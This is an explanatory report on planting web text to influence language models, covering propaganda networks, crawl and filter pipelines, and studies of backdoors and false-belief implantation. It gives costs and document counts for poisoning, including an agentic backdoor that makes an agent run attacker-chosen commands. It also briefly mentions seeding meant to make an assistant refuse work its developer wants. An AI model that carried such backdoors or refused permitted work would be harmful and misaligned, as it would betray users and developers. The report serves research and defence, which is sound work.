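# The economics of planting web text to influence AI models, and of defending against it

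## How does web text reach a language model, and who plants text for it?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, called a token. Developers train these models on trillions of tokens, most of which come from the public web. Because anyone can publish on the web, anyone can try to influence what a model later writes about a war, a politician or a product.

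Seeding means publishing web text to influence AI models that read it, and a seeder is the person or organization that does so. The text may be true or false, and the seeder may act openly or covertly. Poisoning is seeding, or an experiment imitating it, that aims to make a model behave in a way its developer would reject.

One real campaign is the Pravda network, a set of 88 pro-Kremlin websites with no original content. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15 million articles from these sites in 47 languages since June 2023, copied from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites, with about 18,000 more added each day. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) infers that language models may be the intended audience, because the sites are poorly formatted, scroll unreliably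 and have no search function. It also considers simpler motives, such as saturating the web or making a claim believable by repeating it from many sources.

### From web page to chatbot

Before a model can learn from a web page, a crawler, which is a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, has to fetch the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit public archive that releases a new collection roughly every month. The October 2026 collection holds 2.16 billion pages. Some sites block crawlers. Others load their text with a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it saves the page without that text.

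*Pravda in the pipeline*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, but cautions that their presence there does not mean they are in any given model's training data. Crawled pages first go through curation, which means extracting, filtering, deduplicating, weighting and rewriting their text to produce a corpus, the collection of text on which a developer trains a model.

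Most developers release at most a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the data and code, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) can give a count for nearly every step. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
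| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction software first pulls the main text from each page and discards menus and other clutter. Hand-written rules then filter what remains. A blocklist removes known spam and adult sites, and other rules drop documents that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves, or use stock spam phrases. A small program guesses each document's language and keeps only English. A competent review of the Brindle in English passes all of these filters easily, but the language filter removes the same review in Latvian.

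Deduplication comes next. Two thirds of what remained in the Olmo 3 pool were exact copies, many of them from repeat crawls of the same page. Among nearly identical documents, the developers kept the most recently crawled. They also cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (a longish paragraph), leaving at least one occurrence of each. If forty websites reprint the kettle review word for word, the corpus ends up with about one copy.

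The remaining documents then go through a quality classifier, a small model that scores each one. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish helpful explanations and chat transcripts from ordinary web text. They sorted the pool into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by score. They used the score to decide both whether to include a document and how often to repeat it. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times. After training many small models on different mixtures of topics, they also raised the share of science and software. How often a kettle review appears in the training data therefore depends on its subject as well as its writing.

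About one in eighty crawled documents reached the final mix. A distinct page has a better chance, because so many of the discarded documents were duplicates.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. But the developers kept Chinese text as well as English, added a classifier for content their policies prohibit, and adapted full language models to judge quality.

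Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the text of the corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text, and Olmo 3's used 100 billion tokens. About 22 billion of those came from high-scoring Common Crawl pages, so a good page can be used again late in training. Much of the rest was machine-generated, including Reddit discussions that a language model had rewritten as questions and answers. This means a claim on a web page can enter training in different words from those published.

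Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Developers show it examples of instructions and answers, train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and reward it for completing tasks. They assemble this material deliberately, and a stranger's web page cannot enter it directly.

A planted page's influence is hard to remove once a model has learned from it, because retraining is slow and expensive. Training the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialized chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the stages before post-training used over 90% of the computing. If later training can suppress what earlier training taught, DFRLab is wrong to call a full retrain the only fix.

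The kettle review can also reach a chatbot's user through retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages when it answers a question. The page can affect answers without any retraining, and the effect ends when the operator blocks the site. Retrieval is most vulnerable on data voids, which are topics with little reliable text. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) explains in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that a chatbot asked about something the mainstream press has not covered will draw on whatever sites do cover it, and some of those sites exist to spread falsehoods.

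### What a seeder can plant

The Brindle will do for all four cases.

A company that opened in 2019 might publish web pages stating that it dates from 1911. This is an example of planting a fact, and it is easy to check whether it worked by asking the model when the company began.

A company can plant a preference without making a false statement. The maker of the Brindle kettle fills the web with reasons to choose it over a rival, some about safety and some about price, and hopes that a model asked to recommend a kettle will favor it. Such a preference can be real without being visible in any single answer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of preference by taking a sentence that favors one company, swapping in its competitor's name, and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two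 versions. They use pairs such as Boeing and Airbus.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might discuss kettles sensibly but reply with gibberish when a question contains one odd phrase, so a tester who does not know the phrase sees a normal model.

The last case concerns the persona, the character and dispositions a model shows when it acts as an assistant. The maker of the Brindle publishes hundreds of short stories about AI assistants that turn every conversation toward a purchase. The stories don't have to mention kettles. If they work, the assistant also becomes pushy about subjects the seeder never thought of, such as holidays and mortgages. This case is the hardest of the four to check because no single question tests for it.

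Planted text counts as poisoning if the developer would reject it. The false founding date presumably qualifies, but an honest page of reasons to buy a Brindle probably doesn't, even though its publisher wrote it with a chatbot in mind.

### Who seeds, and what they count as success

States want models to repeat their account of events. *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* (Maxwell, 2025) reports a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Moscow propagandist, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI." *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions. A plan for Germany reported 200,000 finished web pages and set monthly quotas for editing 100 articles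 aimed at search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. These quotas measure the work done, not whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

The files also include a proposal for a Wikipedia clone aimed at Armenia, dated two months before its June 2026 election. A hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style Armenian sites, and Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the target of Russian false stories, won decisively. The wider effort failed electorally, though it may still have influenced AI models.

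Commercial seeders measure success by the customers they gain. They want an assistant to name their product when someone asks what to buy, and much of what they do is ordinary marketing. Common Crawl has published advice to businesses on why their content "needs to exist" in AI training data, and it offers search marketers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl. Other commercial work is less open. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) describes paid edits to Wikipedia, a key source for chatbots, that partners at a public relations firm ordered to promote clients' reputations.

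Ideological groups mostly want to persuade people, and may think about the models only as an afterthought. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines what it calls cyborg propaganda, in which a central hub uses AI to supply supporters with many differently worded versions of a message. Apart from persuasion, the paper identifies a risk that a large volume of partisan text gets into training corpora and biases later models. Such a campaign counts as seeding, in the sense used here, only once its organizers start writing for the models too, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether they have.

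Saboteurs plant text to degrade a model, so they don't need to persuade anyone. Graf and colleagues list this as one of an attacker's two broad aims, alongside steering the model's users. The model might comply with harmful requests, or answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that people cannot get useful answers on those subjects. If the developer has to withdraw the model, a saboteur has succeeded, but a propagandist has wasted money, because propagandists need people to keep using and trusting the model.

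Some people plant text because they want AI to behave better. They think a model learns what an AI assistant is like partly from what people have written about AI, and that the web's many stories about murderous robots teach it the wrong thing. So they publish essays and fiction about honest, careful machines. Their goal is to change the model's persona, which is harder to measure than the goal of any other group in this section. Many developers would welcome such a change, and in those cases the planting isn't poisoning. But good intentions aren't enough to rule out poisoning, because an activist may want an assistant that refuses work its developer wants done.

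### Why this is an economic contest

Seeders and developers each choose how much to spend, and each responds to what the other has done. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes one developer's response. Citing the Pravda network, the team filtered Russian-language text by topic to remove state propaganda, which it believes no one had done before when training a language model. It argued that an unfiltered sample would be lopsided anyway because Russian law suppresses competing views on those topics. The filter may also remove honest Russian text on the same topics.

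The inclusion probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt to plant a document gets it into the final corpus. According to Graf and colleagues, a seeder who wants *n* documents in the corpus must make about *n/p* attempts. If each attempt costs *c*, the total cost is about *cn/p*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the maker of the Brindle wants 100 planted pages in a corpus, each attempt costs ten cents, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The maker then needs 10,000 attempts, which cost $1,000. If it expects $5,000 of extra profit from the pages, planting them is worthwhile. If the developer improves its filters until only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the cost rises to $10,000, and the maker would do better to buy advertisements. The filters deter the maker by raising the cost, even though the developer has not identified any planted pages and each one published still has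 some chance of getting in. In this example, any success rate below 0.2% would make planting unprofitable.

The formula gives an average, and it overstates the prospects of a seeder who makes little effort. It treats every attempt as having the same independent chance of success, but 10,000 copies of one page succeed or fail together. It also holds everything else fixed, whereas a seeder can respond to a better filter by writing better pages, automating the work to lower *c*, acquiring a site that filters already favor, or targeting retrieval instead of training data. Buyers also differ in how much they will pay, so a price that deters a kettle company may not deter a state-backed contractor.

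Developers also spend computing and staff time on defense, and they lose good text that they filter out by mistake. But they would have built some of the filters that seeders must get past even if seeding did not exist, because filtering also improves training. The Olmo 3 team removed spam and duplicates because models learn better without them, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* likewise attributes more efficient learning to strict filtering.

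Seeders ultimately care about the cost per unit of influence, which is the spending needed for a given lasting change in a deployed model's answers. They can choose when to publish and pick a topic on which hardly anyone else has written. Developers can inspect the whole corpus and change their filters after the seeder has paid for the text. An advantage is structural if it remains after both sides have adapted. To compare the two sides, we can ask whether an extra dollar spent on defense raises the seeder's cost of the same influence by more or less than a dollar.

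## How many planted documents does it take to change a model?

In the formula *cn/p*, a seeder's cost rises in proportion to *n*, the number of planted documents that must reach the corpus. Researchers used to express *n* as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, a model trained on more data takes more planted documents to change. For Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 12 million documents of 500 tokens each. To plant that many, the Pravda network would have to get about four fifths of everything it has published into the corpus.

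Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data, is enough to change a model. For at least one simple backdoor, a small fixed number was enough.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through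 each corpus and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured the backdoor's effect using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. Gibberish has much higher perplexity than fluent prose. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. They didn't test any numbers in between, so the true threshold may be lower than 250.

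Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was the same even though the share was more than 20 times smaller.

Two further experiments had similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still followed the number of planted samples the model had processed. In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the finished model further on a small dataset. Between 50 and 90 planted examples gave the language switch a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

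To see how this affects a seeder's budget, suppose that each attempt costs ten cents and one in a hundred succeeds, the same hypothetical figures used for the Brindle kettle. Suppose also that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a model trained on 10 million documents, and that the developer then moves to a corpus of 10 billion.

| | 10 million documents | 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share that 250 documents make up | 1 in 40,000 (0.0025%) | 1 in 40 million (0.0000025%) |
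| Documents needed if the number matters | 250 | 250 |
| Cost | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Documents needed if the share matters | 250 | 250,000 |
| Cost | $2,500 | $2.5 million |

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus, a corpus a thousand times larger gives the developer no extra protection. Souly and colleagues argue that a larger corpus makes the developer more vulnerable, because it draws on more pages that somebody could tamper with, but they did not measure this effect.

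I would not apply the figure directly to a current commercial model, and the researchers did not either. Their largest corpus was about one twenty-third the size of Olmo 3's.

 JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 80 times as much text as they used.

The backdoor was also simple and low-stakes. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the planted samples, but they had only three cases to compare, so they drew no general rule. A small-scale simulation of post-training brought the backdoor's success rate on Pythia close to zero.

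### Why a fixed number can be enough

At each training step, the training program adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable in that context. As a rough approximation, suppose that a model ends up giving each continuation a probability equal to its share of all the continuations in the corpus for that context. If *k* planted documents give one continuation and *m* other documents give a different one, the planted continuation gets a probability of

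*k* / (*k* + *m*).

A rare trigger appears in no ordinary document, so *m* is zero and the fraction stays at 1 however large the corpus grows. The seeder only needs *k* to be large enough for the model to learn the pattern, and 100 documents were presumably too few.

When a subject is already well covered, planted documents have to compete with the existing ones, so their share of the corpus matters. If one document in 10,000 gives Paris as the capital of France, a corpus of 10 million documents contains 1,000 of them, and a corpus of 10 billion contains a million. A seeder who wants the model to answer "Berlin" half the time must match that number, so the number of planted documents has to grow in proportion to the corpus.

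The Brindle's founding date is somewhere in between. If only 40 pages on the whole web give the correct year, 2019, then *m* can't exceed 40 by much in any corpus, and a few hundred pages giving 1911 would far outnumber them. On this account, the useful quantity is the planted share of the text *on that subject*, and in a data void a small fixed number of documents can be a large share.

Real models depart from simple counting in at least two ways. Training on clean text weakens a backdoor, even though the text never mentions the trigger. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also tend to learn more from the same examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest offsets the effect of the extra text.

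### A harder backdoor needs more

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that they then turned into agents, which run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when it saw the trigger. This behavior had to survive a full course of clean post-training, which the gibberish backdoor never went through.

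The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or roughly half a million documents. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. For their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, an ordinary string that might occur in a user's own files triggered the command on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string that the attacker must insert did so on only 10.5%. When they poisoned only about 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, even though this was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment.

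The counting account doesn't easily explain the gap between the two triggers, since the rare string did worse despite having less competing text. The results do support the idea that larger models learn more from the same planted text. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of data, and success with the ordinary string rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

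### Beliefs have to compete with other text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how the share of false text in training data affects a model's answers. They continued training existing models on a corpus made up entirely of statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half were false, and passed 55% when nine tenths or more were false.

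Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the false share was fairly close to the false share of the text, as simple counting would predict. But the corpus stayed the same size throughout, so a higher share of false statements also meant a larger number of them, and the experiment cannot show that share alone caused the effect. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, contrary to the idea that familiar facts are safest. This may be because the experiment lacked the mass of true text that protects a familiar fact in pretraining.

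In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct tests, the models then favored the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. Training on 500 statements per fact was much less reliable, with two of the smaller models still favoring the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

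The models then used the same facts in a game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight city cards, relying only on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The rule picked the false capital in 2.7–21.3% of games, which was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than with models trained on true statements. So a seeder who checks the result by asking "What is the capital of France?" will greatly overestimate the effect of 1,000 statements.

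A false story may need fewer documents. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on 100 passages from Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text, and most of the prompts didn't mention arson. But the 100 passages made up 1.76% of the text in a short training run, a larger share than anyone planting text could expect in pretraining.

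### From 2,000 to 10,000 documents for a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how many documents it takes to implant a belief in a model. The researchers had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true, then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 of them. The belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens.

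The number of documents needed depended on the false claim. By 10,000 documents, the model reliably accepted plausible falsehoods, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. For blatant ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, belief kept growing as the researchers added documents. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer was a good predictor of how well the planting would work. This fits the competition account, because that probability partly reflects the model's earlier training text.

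Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, so 10,000 would cost between $4 and $20. For plausible facts, the researchers could also use fewer distinct documents and repeat them more often. A corpus like Olmo 3's could supply some of that repetition, because its developers may include a high-scoring page seven times.

These results don't establish that a false fact takes 8 to 40 times as many documents as a backdoor. Slocum and colleagues mixed the planted documents half and half with ordinary web text, whereas 10,000 documents would be about one in 315,000 of the web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. If they kept the half-and-half mixture at every dose, the experiment shows that the number of planted documents matters when their share of the training text is fixed. A seeder needs to know whether the same number of documents would have less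 effect at a smaller share, which that design can't show.

Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training text weakens the planted belief, while a page in a pretraining corpus may be followed by trillions of other tokens. But early pretraining could favor the seeder, because the model has not yet learned the true answer and the false one has less to displace. Settling the question would require repeating the 72-model experiment with false facts in place of the trigger, which none of these studies did.

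Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, varied the number of documents per fact, but their figures answer a different question. They wanted a model that would accept any fact placed in its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about 40 false facts, then put 80 *other* false facts in its prompt and counted how often it treated them as its own knowledge. The untrained model did so at a rate of 0.08. The rate was 0.21 with one document per training fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. (A sentence in the paper gives 0.08 for one document, but its table assigns that figure to the untrained model.)

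These rates measure a model's general tendency to accept what the prompt contains, not how many documents it takes to plant a particular fact. Variety increased that tendency more than repetition did. In a separate series with 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and to 0.86 with 10,000.

### Preferences and personas

For preferences, such as favoring the Brindle over its rival, nobody has separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues found roughly the same shift across model sizes, but they held the planted share constant, so larger models also received more planted text.

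Changing a model's persona seems to take far more documents. Researchers have shifted a persona during pretraining with documents that made up about 1% of the training tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 59 billion tokens, or 118 million documents of 500 tokens. Even if a hundredth of that were enough, an attacker would need more than a million documents. A persona has no rare trigger to separate it from other text, so the planted documents may have to compete with much of what people write about AI or in the style of an assistant.

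### Damage to the whole model

Some saboteurs don't care about any particular answer and want the model to be worse in general. For them, share is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text:

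Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

The results fit a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where Δ is the damage and ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent *a* determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Halving the poisoned share halves the damage if *a* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *a* is 2. Both *C* and *a* changed during training and rose with model size, so measuring the damage to one model is not enough to predict the damage to another.

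The fitted exponent *a* was not a whole number, which is surprising. Training moves a model toward the parameters that minimize its error. A small poisoned share ε shifts that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near a smooth minimum, error rises with the square of the distance, so it should rise with ε², and *a* should be 2.

Halder and colleagues trace the discrepancy to rare examples that carry a lot of information. If a training method caps the influence of extreme examples, a higher cap lets the model learn more from rare clean examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence. The best cap depends on how much poison there is, and this tradeoff can produce a fractional exponent.

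They solve a simplified regression model exactly, using a number *q* that is larger when extreme examples are rarer. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, *a* = *q*/(*q* + 2). If data is ample compared with parameters, *a* = 2 − 2/*q*. With *q* = 3, *a* is 0.6 in the first case, where halving the poison removes about a third of the damage, and about 1.33 in the second, where it removes about 60%. They hypothesize that limited training time acts as the cap in actual language models.

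The power law can't predict whether a backdoor will work, because Δ measures average quality on clean text, where the trigger never appears. A well-made backdoor leaves that average almost unchanged. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Halder and colleagues also used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. Making a model worse in general therefore takes more planted text as corpora grow, but making it produce gibberish after a single phrase may not.

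## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by putting 250 documents directly into the corpus. A real seeder can only publish text on the web and hope that a crawler saves it and the developer's filters keep it. The number of documents a seeder would have to publish to get 250 into the corpus depends on the inclusion probability, *p*.

### Comments on other people's pages

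Graf and colleagues estimate *p* with a method they call HALFLIFE. In their main case, the planted text is a comment under somebody else's article or blog post. They measure the chance that a page accepts outside text, the chance that text extraction software captures the comment, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. They measure each chance only among pages that passed the earlier steps, so they can multiply the three:

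*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

A search of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 collection found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they worked on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction software that the Olmo 3 team used. The planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.

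The third number covers the Olmo 3 pipeline's rule-based filters, language filter and quality classifier combined. Deduplication did not change the result.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled page | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction captures the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
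| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give the success rate as 0.15% in their introduction, which would lower the number of attempts to about 167,000.

These filters judge whole pages, so a short comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a good article. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments passed 5.5%, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

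### What 190,000 attempts would cost

About 97 in 100 of those attempts end when a program checks the page, at almost no cost, and finds no comments. The seeder only has to write comments for the other 6,300 or so pages. At the hypothetical ten cents each, that costs $630 instead of $19,000.

The language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, mostly because they aren't in English. A seeder who avoids those pages needs about 2,600 comments, if the other rates stay the same.

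But some pages that display comments don't let strangers add any. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. A seeder who uses only those pages has a *p* of about 0.03% and must look at about 820,000 pages, but still has to write about 6,300 comments.

Sites may also have defenses against automated posting that the researchers couldn't see in a saved page. And site owners delete spam. The simulation doesn't account for this, because it replaced comments that owners had allowed to stay. If owners delete nine in ten planted comments before the crawler arrives, the seeder needs 63,000 comments, and the cost rises to $6,300.

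HALFLIFE also treats a page as either in the corpus or out of it, without counting repeats. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best pages, so one comment under an excellent article could appear in training several times.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. To reach that scale, a seeder would have to comment on every page in the archive that has comments, which would take about 8.6 billion comments across Olmo 3's 252.6 billion crawled pages.

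### Advertisements almost never get in

A seeder could instead pay to put text on other people's pages through programmatic advertisements. Advertising networks sell these by automated auction and insert them as a page loads, without the site owner approving each one. Graf and colleagues also applied HALFLIFE to these advertisements and found that they almost never reach a corpus.

Researchers examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. In 92.9% of the slots, the archive held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads through a script that the crawler doesn't run. Another 0.15% held image banners without text. The researchers found no text advertisements, though they couldn't classify the remaining 6.9% of slots.

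When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser and let the scripts run, no advertiser's text appeared in the pages themselves. About three quarters of the ad slots showed an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Only 5.6% of slots put text in the page itself. Two thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills a slot, and the rest was stray code.

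When *p* is close to zero, *cn/p* is enormous even if each advertisement is cheap. The maker of the Brindle can use these advertisements to reach people, but not to reach a model through its training data. Sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher places directly may be different, but Graf and colleagues did not analyze them.

### Other filters give other answers

HALFLIFE's estimate comes from a single open pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran planted text through reproductions of the pipelines behind three open corpora, C4, FineWeb and DCLM. Some of the text came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers, and some came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages.

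| Share that survives | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 3.6% | 5.6–6.7% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text did better than ordinary pages under C4 and FineWeb because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English.

If pages with comments survive as often as ordinary pages and extraction never loses the comment, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 48,000 attempts under C4, 85,000 under FineWeb and 3.7 million under DCLM. The DCLM figure is very uncertain because only about four of the 1,904 ordinary pages (0.2%) survived.

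A developer who relies on generally strict filters like DCLM's to keep planted text out also loses a great deal of good text. DCLM's filters kept 1.2% of a sample from the finished FineWeb corpus, which another team had already filtered for quality.

The choice of extraction software also affects which pages survive. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) kept DCLM's filters fixed and changed only the program that extracts text from each page. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one of three programs survived with more than one. Combining the survivors from all three and slightly loosening the filters for two yielded 71% more text without hurting the model's scores on standard tests. This would presumably let in more planted pages too, so a developer who is short of data has a reason to accept a higher *p*.

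### Campaign sites in Common Crawl

A seeder who owns a website can post without permission, but the crawler still has to save the pages. HALFLIFE leaves out this step because Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already saved.

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the sites of known influence campaigns. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the number probably grew because Common Crawl's crawler had come to treat the site as more valuable.

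The site was growing much faster than the archived part of it. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English-language hub as of October 2026. If the hub grew at the same rate as the rest of the network, it had about 1.4 million in November 2025, and Common Crawl had saved roughly 3% of them.

This allows a rough estimate of *p* for an article on a seeder's own site. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of ordinary pages, or about 30% of the English ones if all the survivors were English. Multiplying 3% by 30% gives a *p* of about 0.9%, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 28,000 articles. The Pravda network publishes that many in under two days across all its languages. Its articles would probably survive less often, because they are copies, which deduplication often removes.

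### From the archive to the model

DFRLab expects Pravda's archived articles to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but it couldn't test this. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without post-training whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab instead tested older campaigns by giving the model the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could continue the text word for word.

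The model reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. The model did not do the same for text from RRN, a news site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

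Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public relations firms, mostly failed at the crawling step. Its pages load articles with a script, so the archived copies DFRLab checked were empty. Crawlers did capture press releases on the same sites.

DFRLab treats RRN as a case of archived pages that never reached training, but the test doesn't prove that Meta excluded them. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so Meta could have trained Llama on each RRN article once and Llama would still be unable to reproduce it.

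The RT test is better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a whole article it never saw. But the model may have learned the article from another site that reprinted it. And a model that can complete the article from its opening sentence won't necessarily repeat the false story when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

When a developer releases its corpus, researchers can search it directly. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved, and found one. That is about what their reproduction of FineWeb's filters predicts, since it had kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages. One page is very little evidence, but it does come from a real corpus, and HALFLIFE has not been checked against one.

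Openly published state media gets into filtered corpora in far larger quantities. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb. Many of these may be repeats, because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. Removing duplicates across all crawls would cut the paper's full collection of state media from 118 million articles to 58 million.

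State media from all countries makes up 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share is higher in some languages with little web text, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, with outlets classified by their 2025 status. Much of the recent rise came after independent outlets began blocking crawlers, which left government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining pages.

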